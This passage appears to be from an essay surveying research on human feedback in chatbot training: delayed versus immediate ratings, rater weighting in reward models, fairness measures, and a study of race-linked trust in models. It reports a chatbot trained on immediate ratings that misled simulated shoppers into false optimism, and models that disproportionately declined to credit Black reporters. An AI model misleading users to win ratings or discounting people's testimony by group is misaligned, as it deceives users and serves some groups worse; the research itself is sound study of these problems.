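After a month, people who had used the warm versions felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people who had used the cold ones. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. But their emotional health was no better, with an estimated difference of 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Their social health, which covers loneliness and contact with other people, wasn't detectably better either.

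Kirk and colleagues based that assessment on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing, not on a clinician's judgement. Because it rests on what people said about themselves, it is a stronger objection to the protesters' claims than an expert's opinion would be. But it is an average over the general population. If 1% of people had improved by a full standard deviation and everyone else had stayed the same, the average would have risen by only 0.01 standard deviations, which is well within the margin of error. The people who most wanted GPT-4o back had chosen it themselves, and some had used it for far longer than a month. To test their claims, researchers would have to study people like them.

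### Comfort, clarity, accuracy and long-term benefit

Users and experts often seem to disagree about whether an answer is good when they are really judging different things. Users are the better judges of comfort. If the back-pain patient says that answer A made her feel less guilty about resting, no specialist can correct her, though a specialist can dispute how much comfort should count.

Only the patient can say whether an answer seemed clear to her, but she can find it clear and still misunderstand it. A physician reading it on her behalf can't easily judge how clear it is, because a physician already knows what it is supposed to mean. The best check is to ask the patient to explain in her own words what she would do next, and have a physician compare her explanation with what the answer meant.

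Experts should usually prevail on medical accuracy. A user's rating is weak evidence of whether two drugs are safe together, and users may rate a confident error above an honest "it depends". There are exceptions when the medical facts include the patient's own symptoms, which doctors often fail to record. Experts can also all make the same mistake, especially about patients whom research has neglected.

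Neither users nor experts can observe long-term benefit when a chatbot gives its answer, so both have to predict it. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the warm and cold chatbots as equally helpful throughout the month. These immediate ratings of helpfulness matched the wellbeing results quite well, but ratings of how engaging the chatbots were did not. A company that asked only whether people enjoyed the conversation would have chosen the warm version, even though the helpfulness ratings gave no reason to prefer it.

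A user gives a single thumbs-up for all four questions, so an expert who overrules it discards the user's good evidence about comfort along with the weak evidence about accuracy.

### Asking the same person later

A later rating can correct a user's forecast without replacing her values. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make this argument formally. In a simplified version, let $u(o)$ be how good an outcome $o$ is by the user's own standards, and let $b(o)$ be how likely she thinks it is after reading the chatbot's answer. Her rating at that moment reflects

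$$\sum_o b(o)\,u(o)$$

A chatbot can raise the rating a user gives before she knows the outcome by giving advice that leads to better outcomes, or by making her too optimistic. Once she knows the outcome $o$, her rating reflects its value to her, $u(o)$, and false optimism no longer raises it.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. An 8K set would be worth 1 to her, any other set −1, and buying nothing 0. If a chatbot falsely assures her that one set is 8K and she is 90% convinced, she rates that answer $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$, while she would rate an honest answer 0. After delivery, she rates the false answer −1 and would still rate an honest one 0, so she now prefers honesty even though what she wants in a television hasn't changed. An expert who overruled her might also have prevented the purchase, but he could have imposed his own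 view of which television she needed.

Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. Another AI model played the shopper, simulated what happened after each decision, and gave the ratings. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to shoppers fell below zero. When the ratings came after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and benefit both rose. In a separate study with human participants, chatbots trained on these later ratings again did better on both measures.

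The simulation works for televisions because the product description contains the right answer. For back pain, the simulator would need information about whether the patient could start following answer B on a bad day. If it wrongly predicted that she could, the chatbot would learn from a success that never happened. Liang and colleagues point out that such errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so it has no incentive to mislead her. That seems right, but an honest chatbot trained on false assumptions about her life would still give her bad advice.

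Real delayed ratings avoid this problem, and some evidence suggests they differ from immediate ones. In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead was 4 points. People had grown a little tired of the warm versions and had come to like the cold ones more than they did at first. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term ratings typically used in training overestimate how much people will like such warmth in the long run.

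Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks the same person about the same answer twice. After someone asks a chatbot about a holiday, for example, BITE asks them to rate qualities such as clarity, accuracy and trustworthiness. When a related event follows, such as a booking confirmation by email, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Eight people used BITE for two weeks and gave 71 follow-up answers. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward. People said they changed their minds because they had checked the advice or looked at other options, not just because time had passed. With eight participants and a result for trust that was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.045$) among several qualities tested, the study is better evidence that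 the method works than of how users in general behave.

One problem with delayed ratings is that people drop out. Suppose that after a month, 60 of 100 users are pleased with some advice and 40 regret it. If 80% of the pleased users answer the follow-up but only 30% of the others do, the company gets 48 good ratings and 12 bad ones, and thinks 80% of users are happy when the true figure is 60%. Another problem is privacy, because the company learns a lot about people's lives. BITE uses emails and browsing history to choose when to ask for a rating, so it asks for consent before sharing anyone's browsing records.

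The chatbot may also have changed the person who gives the later rating. Kirk and colleagues grouped people by how their feelings changed over the month and found that 23% liked the chatbot less while becoming more attached to it. These people's later answers would count against the chatbot if they were asked whether they enjoy the conversations, but in its favour if they were asked whether they would miss it. A follow-up therefore needs to include questions about what the advice was for, such as sleep, work or pain, as well as about the chatbot.

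Experts need to check advice about drug doses before patients receive it, because follow-up ratings would reveal a dangerous dose too late. For the back-pain question, there is time to run a trial. A company could have specialists remove anything unsafe from both answers, then give A or B at random to several hundred patients who agree to take part. It could ask them after their next bad day what they had managed to do, and after six months how much pain they had. The company could then check both the specialist's forecast and the patients' own against these reports.

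Training on real ratings of this kind has barely begun. Gebreegziabher and colleagues only collect them, and leave open which of a person's two ratings a system should learn from. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes current training methods as using only immediate preferences, and calls for datasets that follow people's preferences as they change. It also proposes that AI systems look in users' messages for signs that the users are losing skills, and that developers use those signs as a reward signal. This could catch harm that people don't notice in themselves, but it would also be a third-party judgement, made by a model, about people the company could have asked.

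## What steady discounting does to a model's behaviour

A company can reduce someone's influence on a chatbot by screening them out, giving them a low reliability score, or letting experts write the checklist. The discount may hardly matter in a single comparison, but if the same people lose influence in every comparison, the finished chatbot can answer differently.

### How a discount changes the answer

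Suppose someone with back pain asks a chatbot whether to go to a friend's wedding during a flare-up. Answer A encourages them to go, and answer B helps them write an apology and stay at home. Among the raters, 70% have no chronic pain and choose A 60% of the time. The other 30% live with chronic pain and choose A only 10% of the time. (So here, unlike in the earlier example, A is the answer that people in pain mostly reject.)

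Write $n_g$ for group $g$'s share of the raters, $w_g$ for the weight of each member's ratings, and $p_g$ for how often its members choose A. As before, $d$ is the gap $r(A) - r(B)$. A reward model with one score per answer needs a single $d$ for everybody, and training looks for the one that makes this penalty smallest:

$$-\sum_g n_g w_g \big[\,p_g \log \sigma(d) + (1-p_g)\log \sigma(-d)\,\big]$$

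The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when $\sum_g n_g w_g\,(p_g - \sigma(d)) = 0$. Solving for $\sigma(d)$ gives

$$\sigma(d) = s = \frac{\sum_g n_g w_g\, p_g}{\sum_g n_g w_g} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad d = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Here $s$ is the weighted share of choices that went to A, and the fitted gap is its log-odds.

With equal weights, $s = 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 45\%$, so B leads by 0.20 points. If each rater with chronic pain counts half as much as the others, $s = (0.42 + 0.015)/(0.70 + 0.15)$, or about 51%, and A leads by 0.05 points. A and B tie when the weight $w$ on each rater with chronic pain is about 0.58, where $0.42 + 0.03w$ is half of $0.7 + 0.3w$.

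The gap has moved by only a quarter of a point, but the reinforcement learning step can magnify it. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, its odds of giving A after ideal training are

$$e^{d/\beta} = \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is 1, the chance of A equals $s$, so the discount raises it from 45% to 51%. When $\beta$ is 0.1, training raises the odds to the tenth power, so the same discount moves the chance of A from about 12% to 62%.

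Under equal weights, a rater with chronic pain would get the answer she would choose 81% of the time. The discount lowers this to 41%, and raises the figure for other raters only from 42% to 52%. Each rater with chronic pain therefore loses about four times as many percentage points as each other rater gains.

The effect is this large because the vote was close. If only 5% of raters had chronic pain, A would get 57.5% of the choices at equal weight, and the chatbot would give it 95% of the time. Halving that group's weight would raise the 95% to 97%. A group that small loses with or without a discount, so giving its members full weight wouldn't help them much.

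### What a single score leaves out

The inputs to the reward model in this example don't show which raters have chronic pain. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's ratings but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, what instructions they had, and how tired they were.

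Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to university. It could mention the Pell Grant, which is government aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from a mention and 20% gain 20 units. The average user gains 3.2 units, but the fitted scores favour leaving the grant out by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.4 points. This happens even though all the raters have the same weight, because the ratings record which answer each student preferred but not how much was at stake.

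Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, an ordinary reward model ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, a model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and a small penalty on extreme scores. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly, but the result is a good guide to how they tend to rank answers.

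The Borda count can favour a compromise, and discounting some raters can make that compromise lose. Suppose a third answer, C, suggests going to the wedding for an hour. 60% of raters rank the answers A, C, B, and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. A has a Borda count of 60%, because 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. C has 70%, the average of 40% against A and 100% against B. C therefore scores highest, although most raters prefer A to C. If the 40% count half as much, A rises to 75% and C falls to 62.5%. A wins whenever each of their rankings has less than three-quarters of the weight of another rater's.

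The Borda count also lets raters gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like C least, its Borda count would fall to 40%, and A would win without any discount.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model does rank answers by their average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That may be roughly true of tiredness, but it isn't true of the Pell Grant, where hidden context matters a great deal for one answer and very little for the others. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. Giving strong preferences more influence wouldn't always be good either, since they point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

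In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use distortion to measure how bad the loss can get. Distortion is the average benefit of the best possible chatbot divided by the average benefit of the trained one, so a distortion of 2 means users get half the benefit they could have had. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that user's own values. As in the earlier formula for a person's choices, $k$ is how reliably people pick the answer they value more.

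Suppose that 20% of users value answer X at 1 and all other answers at 0, while 80% value X at 0 and all other answers at 0.1. With $k = 5$, the 20% choose X over another answer 99% of the time, and the 80% choose it 38% of the time. Overall, X wins half its comparisons. Every other comparison is also an even split, so nothing in the data distinguishes X from the other answers, although X is worth 0.20 to the average user and each of the others is worth 0.08. The 20% already choose X nearly every time, so they can't show how much more they care. If their ratings count half as much, X wins only 45% of its comparisons and looks like the worst answer.

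Gölz and colleagues use a population like this to prove that, if each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

The limit is about 1.08 when $k$ is 1 and 2.5 when $k$ is 5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score.

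Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee. For large $k$, its worst case is at least about twice the limit, and it can grow exponentially with $k$ when training also keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. In the exponential case, raters mostly compare each of two answers with a third that the chatbot hardly ever gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and these are the only two the chatbot can realistically choose between. In the same analysis, Direct Preference Optimization has this problem too.

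These are worst cases in populations the researchers designed to be difficult, so they don't show how much benefit an ordinary chatbot loses. The exponential result also requires a large mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers the chatbot tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens without that mismatch.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) presents another impossibility result about what a single reward can represent when people's preferences differ. The wedding example shows why the limit exists. A reward model trained only on the raters without chronic pain would put A ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.4 points, while one trained only on the raters with chronic pain would put B ahead by $\log(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.2 points. No single gap fits both groups, and adjusting the weights only changes which group the model fits badly.

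### Measuring who is served badly

*From Efficiency to Equity* borrows measures of income inequality to test how evenly preference models serve people. One of them is the Gini coefficient. If $x_u$ is how well (or badly) the model predicts user $u$'s choices, $N$ is the number of users and $\bar{x}$ is the average, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{u}\sum_{v} |x_u - x_v|}{2N^2\,\bar{x}}$$

One measure of inequality between users is 0 when the model does equally well for everyone, and increases with the typical difference between two users. Another, the Kuznets ratio, compares the top fifth of users with the bottom fifth. The study also reports the largest gap between any two users, which fits the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging an arrangement by how the worst-off fare under it.

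The researchers first applied these measures to PickScore, a model that predicts which of two AI-generated images a person will prefer. Among users with more than 20 test comparisons, it predicted 65% of choices correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 18 points between users. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most about 11 points with that many comparisons, so most of the variation probably reflects real differences between users. Accuracy was 2.4 times as high for the best-served fifth of users as for the worst-served fifth. The model that PickScore was built on was less accurate and even more uneven, with a ratio of 3.5, so training on people's preferences had improved accuracy and reduced the gap between users.

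The results were the opposite for a model that predicted how funny people would find 100 jokes. During training, its average error fell, but the Gini coefficient and the largest error rose. When it was trained on conventionally rescaled scores, errors for the worst-served fifth of users were nearly five times those for the best-served fifth. A more elaborate rescaling cut the ratio to 2.8, but the average error more than tripled, although the rescaling may have changed the units. An inequality measure has to be read alongside the average, because a model can also become more equal by serving everyone badly.

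*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison for chatbots. It measures how often each of nine reward models agreed with the choices of more than 1,500 people in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. It then compares agreement across nine characteristics of those people. The table gives the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

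| Characteristic | Smallest gap in any of the nine models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |

Most of the differences by ethnicity, location and religion were statistically significant. But the gap between the highest and lowest group tends to be larger when there are many groups and some are small, which may partly explain why religion stands out. One model's 10.1-point gap by religion was not statistically significant ($p = 0.22$).

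Two other studies measured the scores themselves. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences between groups in all eight reward models it tested, although the differences were smaller in two of the best-performing models. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that one reward model scored the same answer higher when the question mentioned a white or male person. These results show that reward models can treat groups differently, but they aren't evidence that anybody discounted raters from those groups.

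### Under-sampling, discounting and real disagreement

A gap in service doesn't reveal its own cause. In the weighted share, a group's influence depends only on $n_g w_g$, the product of its size and its weight. Very different histories can therefore produce exactly the same reward model:

| What happened | Raters with chronic pain | Weight of each | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company discounted them | 30% | 0.5 | 51% |
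| It recruited too few of them, from a population where they are 30% | 18% | 1 | 51% |
| It recruited them in proportion, and they are 18% of the population | 18% | 1 | 51% |

If the company discounted these raters, it can restore their weight without collecting new data. If it recruited too few, it can give more weight to the ones it has, but then a few people speak for many, and one careless rater does more damage. Recruiting more raters is better, especially because they may raise questions nobody else would think to ask. If the company recruited and weighted everyone proportionately, the two groups want different things, and more data would only confirm that.

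A group can also get a low score because its members' choices are hard to predict. Even the best possible model can't match someone who scores the same greeting differently each time, as one person in PRISM did. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 Americans whether a moderator should treat pairs of similar comments alike, and found signs that some groups are harder to predict than others. Some groups, such as people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict whichever group's answers a model was trained on. Models trained on a group's own answers didn't usually predict that group better than models trained on other groups' answers did.

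The evidence on under-sampling is mixed. Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps they found come from an uneven supply of raters around the world. They didn't test this directly, but two reward models built on the same underlying model had quite different gaps, which they attribute to the preference data. PickScore's accuracy for a user was only weakly related to the number of training examples from that user. The model was nearly as accurate for people who had contributed no training data (64%) as for those who had (65%). In the joke study, everyone rated all 100 jokes, so the inequality can't have come from missing data. The researchers deliberately chose 1,000 people with very different tastes, so real disagreement is the most likely explanation.

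Real disagreement among raters affects how chatbots behave. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings gave less toxic answers than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' or white people's ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' or Black people's. The differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points. However, GPT-4o-mini, another AI model, did the scoring. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than white participants had, so they may have used a different standard. A lower score from GPT-4o-mini therefore doesn't mean that a model would serve them worse.

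To find the cause of a gap, a company needs to know who gave each rating and what weight it had. It can then refit the reward model with equal weights, add ratings from the badly served group to see whether accuracy improves, and ask some people the same question twice to see how predictable they are. Outsiders usually can't do any of this. *From Efficiency to Equity* points out that several widely used datasets, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, don't identify individual raters even by an anonymous number.

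### When badly served people stop rating

People who get bad answers may also stop using the model or stop giving feedback. They would then have less influence on the next version, which could serve them even worse.

Suppose each person's chance of still rating in the next round equals how often the chatbot gives the answer they would choose. In the wedding example, with the discount and $\beta = 0.1$, people with chronic pain would fall from 30% of the raters to 25% after one round and 15% after two. The chance of answer A would rise from 62% to 76% and then 92%. With equal weights, the loop would at first favour people with chronic pain instead, raising their share of the raters to 45% after one round.

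The Stanford course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe a similar loop for an AI assistant that helps with peer review. Senior academics have more time and write longer reviews, so the developers collect more data from them. The assistant then becomes more useful to them, so they use it more and produce still more data. In the slides' model, a 10% advantage becomes 40% after 15 rounds.

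That result depends on the assumption that doubling a group's data more than doubles the quality of its service. If quality is proportional to data raised to a power $\gamma$, then $\gamma$ must be about 1.09 for an advantage to grow from 10% to 40% in 15 rounds. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, the same advantage would shrink to about 2%. Extra data usually brings diminishing returns, which would make the gap close by itself. But the gap could still last if people permanently stop using a chatbot once its service is bad enough, because the chatbot can't learn from them after they leave.

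The Stanford figures come from a mathematical model, not from watching users leave. In 2018 Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues also showed mathematically that training for the best average result can make a badly served minority shrink from round to round. They tested a remedy on a text-autocomplete task, where it made minority users more satisfied, but they didn't observe the whole loop in a chatbot. To show that the loop occurs there, a company would have to track who stops rating, what answers they had received, and whether later versions served people like them worse. People don't always stop giving feedback. The cancer patients in the PRO-TECT trial kept answering their weekly surveys, though their nurses were acting on the answers.

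### Remedies and what they cost

A company that wants to give groups equal influence can train a separate model on each group's ratings and average the results. Lerner and colleagues found that this predicted the judgements of people who belonged to particular combinations of groups better than a single model that counted every rating equally. It may have worked by reducing the dominance of groups that had supplied more labels. But averaging several models often improves predictions anyway, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with fairness. Stanford similarly suggests giving each rater the same total weight, so that people who rate a lot don't dominate. This would have reduced the influence of the few workers who produced most of Anthropic's early data. This also adds noise, because someone who rated three answers would count as much as someone who rated 3,000.

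Companies can also avoid throwing disagreement away before training. Ali and colleagues compared several ways of handling answers that different people had rated differently:

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Use the average rating | 0.229 |
| Use the majority verdict | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

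Keeping every rating also leaves more data to train on, and keeping only unanimous ratings leaves very little. But averages and majority verdicts both reduce each answer to one rating, and averages did much better, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. The study measured toxicity, though, not whether people with minority views preferred the resulting models.

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range signals that people disagree about the answer, even if developers don't know who disagreed. The researchers tried the method on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and made the model cautious by scoring each answer at the low end of its range. On prompts designed to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer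 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious version. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell slightly, from 68% to 66%. This caution steers a chatbot away from answers that some people strongly dislike. It could also steer the chatbot away from mentioning the Pell Grant, which a few users badly need to know about even though most would rather not hear about it.

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the choice of whom to believe explicit. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a new item. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six people with chronic pain and six without, and the system combines the predicted verdicts of raters who fit the description. When practitioners chose their own juries to spot toxic comments, the verdict changed in 14% of cases. The developer still has to choose the jury, but other people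 can see that choice and dispute it. The method needs enough ratings from each person to predict their views, and a predicted verdict can misrepresent that person.

Group-robust training aims to help whichever group the model fits worst. One version, by Ramesh and others (2024), minimises the largest penalty that any group receives. In the wedding example, that penalty is lowest when A and B have equal scores, so the chatbot would give each answer half the time. The result would be the same if 1% of raters had chronic pain instead of 30%. That protects small groups very strongly, perhaps too strongly if a group's ratings are careless. The method can also focus training on a group whose choices nobody could predict.

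*MaxMin-RLHF* instead trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains one chatbot to make the lowest group's reward as high as possible. This requires comparing rewards between groups, but Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. In the wedding example, the best policy gives A 16% of the time if each group's favourite answer scores 0, and 84% of the time if each group's least favourite answer scores 0. (These figures leave out the penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour.) The ratings fit both choices equally well, so somebody has to decide when two groups count as equally well off.

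A company could also retrain a finished reward model to reduce differences between groups. Li and colleagues had an AI model answer controversial questions as a member of each group might, then trained two reward models to give the paired answers more similar scores. The average gap in agreement fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. Both lost between 3 and 11 points on each of four standard tests of quality, and became slightly less accurate for some groups they had predicted well. Taken to its limit, the method would produce a reward model that gives every answer the same score, which would treat all groups equally but be useless. The method also depends on how accurately an AI model can represent each group's views.

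When two groups want different things, one chatbot policy can only divide the disappointment between them. Separate reward models with separate answers can do better, as the wedding example shows when $\beta$ is 0.1:

| Method | Chance of answer A | Others get the answer they would choose | People with chronic pain get theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, equal weights | 12% | 42% | 81% |
| One reward, half weight for people with pain | 62% | 52% | 41% |
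| Group-robust training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Separate rewards and answers | 98% for others, almost 0% for people with pain | 60% | 90% |

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how to do this when people can belong to several groups at once. Their method learns one policy that takes account of each user's groups, and guarantees every group the same limit on distortion that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using simulated comparisons based on those ratings. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under their method, 1.12 when the four coffees were served at random, and 1.28 when Nash learning chose one mixture of coffees for everyone. Nash learning had therefore left the worst-served group worse off than random choice would have, although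 it raised average benefit.

The guarantee requires the company to name the groups in advance and to know which ones each user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues chose their groups partly because the groups' tastes differed from the average, which makes the advantage of separate treatment easier to see. The company also needs much more data to learn the preferences of small groups, because the error for a group shrinks with the square root of its number of ratings. If a group makes up 1% of raters, the company has to collect about 100 times as many ratings in total to learn that group's preferences as precisely as those of the whole population.

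Separate answers also recreate the original problem inside each group. Raters without chronic pain chose A only 60% of the time, but their version of the chatbot gives it 98% of the time, and those who would rather stay at home lose out. Smaller groups would help, and a model for each individual would help most, but each step leaves each model less data to learn from and requires the company to know more about the user. Here it would need to know about her chronic pain, which she may not want to disclose. Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. A website either removes a comment or leaves it up, so its developers still have to decide how much each group's ratings count.

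## How trained models weigh what people tell them

A trained chatbot also has to weigh what people tell it, because users report things it can't check. When the back-pain patient writes that she couldn't start an exercise programme on a bad day, the chatbot can plan around that, treat it as doubtful, or ignore it. No developer decides at this point how much to believe her. Any weight her words get is a by-product of training, and researchers have to test the model to measure it.

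Such tests are difficult because usually nobody knows how much a person's word should count. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having models play a game of chance with a known right answer.

### Two urns and a stranger

In one urn a share $p$ of the chips, more than half, are red, and in the other the same share are blue. A program picks an urn, tells the model how likely it was to pick each one, and shows the model a chip from the urn it picked. A simulated participant then draws another chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The model has to state the probability $q$ that this reporter tells the truth, explain its choice, and estimate which urn the chips came from. The reporter tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this.

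A report of "red" can come from a red chip and a true report, or from a blue chip and a false one. Its probability is therefore $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$ if the urn is red and $(1-p)q + p(1-q)$ if it is blue. The value of the report is how far it should move the log-odds that the urn is red:

$$\ell(q) = \log\frac{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}{(1-p)q + p(1-q)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.7 and the two urns are equally likely before the report.

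| Assumed reliability $q$ | Value of a "red" report | Probability of the red urn afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | −0.85 | 30% |

A model that assumes a reliability of 0.6 discounts the report but still uses it. At 0.5, "red" is equally likely from either urn, so the report doesn't change the model's estimate. Even a reporter who always lies is more useful than that, as were the opposed raters in the robot experiments.

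Arnold and colleagues varied only the description of the reporter. The 22 versions included plain "another participant", irrelevant details such as being left-handed, and single words for race, ethnicity or nationality. Eight described the reporter as a Black or white, male or female professor or elementary-school pupil. The researchers tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some at more than one setting for how much the model reasons before answering, making ten configurations. They ran each version 30 times on each configuration, for a total of 6,600 sessions, and ran another 2,760 sessions in Spanish with the OpenAI models.

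### Declining to assess

Models often put the reporter's reliability at exactly 0.5, which Arnold and colleagues call declining to assess. Declining looks like a separate decision from strong distrust. Strong distrust should have produced some answers slightly above 0.5, but at most 1.4% of sessions in any configuration fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

The table compares reporters whose description included the word Black or white, with 150 sessions for each.

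| Model and reasoning effort | Declined, Black | Declined, white | Average trust when assessed, Black | Average trust when assessed, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
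| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The widest gap, 46% against 9%, comes from a single configuration. Terra declined white reporters somewhat more often, and Opus never declined anyone. The tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, isn't in the table because a safety filter blocked more than half of its sessions before the model answered. The filter blocked 66% of sessions with a Black reporter and 41% with a white reporter. These results show a serious fault in some systems, but not in language models generally.

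Irrelevant details other than race, such as being left-handed, also raised the rate of declining. How often the models' explanations mentioned race depended on the word used for it. When models declined a reporter described as "Black" in English, their explanations mentioned race 65% of the time. In Spanish, they mentioned it 70% of the time for *afrodescendiente* and never for *negro*.

Most often, the models explained that they had no track record for the reporter. A rating of 0.5 is a defensible starting point for a stranger, but the lack of a record can't justify giving different numbers to two strangers who both lack one. Models also gave different numbers with similar explanations. Luna declined a Black professor partly because he had no track record, while Opus said much the same about a white participant and gave him 0.9. The instructions had described 0.5 as "no information", which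 might have encouraged models to choose it. Removing that phrase made declining less common, but the gap remained, at 27% against 3%.

### How an average hides the gap

A company that audits its model by comparing average trust can miss all this. If a model declines a share $\pi$ of the time and gives an average reliability of $d$ otherwise, its overall average is

$$(1-\pi)\,d + \pi \times \tfrac{1}{2}$$

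Luna at high effort declined a Black male professor 27% of the time and a white male professor 10% of the time, yet both averaged 0.77. Working backwards, it must have given them about 0.87 and 0.80 when it did assess them:

$$0.73 \times 0.87 + 0.27 \times 0.5 \approx 0.77 \qquad 0.90 \times 0.80 + 0.10 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

An audit that compared averages would show no difference between the professors. An audit that dropped the declined sessions, as audits commonly do, would show the model favouring the Black professor. Both would miss that the model ignored his report nearly three times as often. This omission matters because extra trust in one conversation doesn't help someone whose report was ignored in another.

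Arnold and colleagues therefore measure the loss from declining separately, as $\pi(d - \tfrac{1}{2})$. For Luna at high effort, this loss is about 0.16 for Black reporters and 0.03 for white ones. They call it an invisibilization deficit, after a Latin American term for leaving Black and Indigenous people out of the categories a society uses to count its members. Arnold and colleagues think the deficit comes from training meant to prevent prejudice, unlike Fricker's testimonial injustice, which starts from a hearer's prejudice.

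### Instructions and track records

Two obvious fixes made matters worse. When the researchers warned Luna, at low effort, that reports "are not always accurate", its average trust in the reporters it assessed fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, but it declined 72% of Black reporters instead of 34%, and 37% of white reporters instead of 13%. Telling it to treat the description as irrelevant made the rates more equal, but only because it then declined most reporters in every group (63% to 93%), including those with no description.

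Scoring the model on its accuracy helped, provided it could learn from the results. In these sessions the same reporter made twelve reports, and after each one the program gave the model a score of

$$1 - (q - t)^2$$

where $t$ is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. Under this rule, a model does best on average by stating the reporter's real reliability. For a reporter who is truthful 80% of the time, a model that says 0.8 averages 0.84 points, and one that says 0.5 averages 0.75.

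When the program scored Luna but never revealed whether reports were true, Luna declined almost everyone and its trust stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. When the program also revealed each chip, Luna's average trust rose from 0.51 to 0.76, with no detectable difference between Black and white reporters. Its updates roughly followed Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates reliability as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ true reports out of $n$. The rule gives 0.5 before any reports and about 0.77 after nine true reports out of eleven. Opus began with more trust, at 0.90 for a Black reporter and 0.82 for a white one, and corrected both as the record grew. In four of the five configurations that played this version, the racial gap in trust fell below 0.02 by the last rounds.

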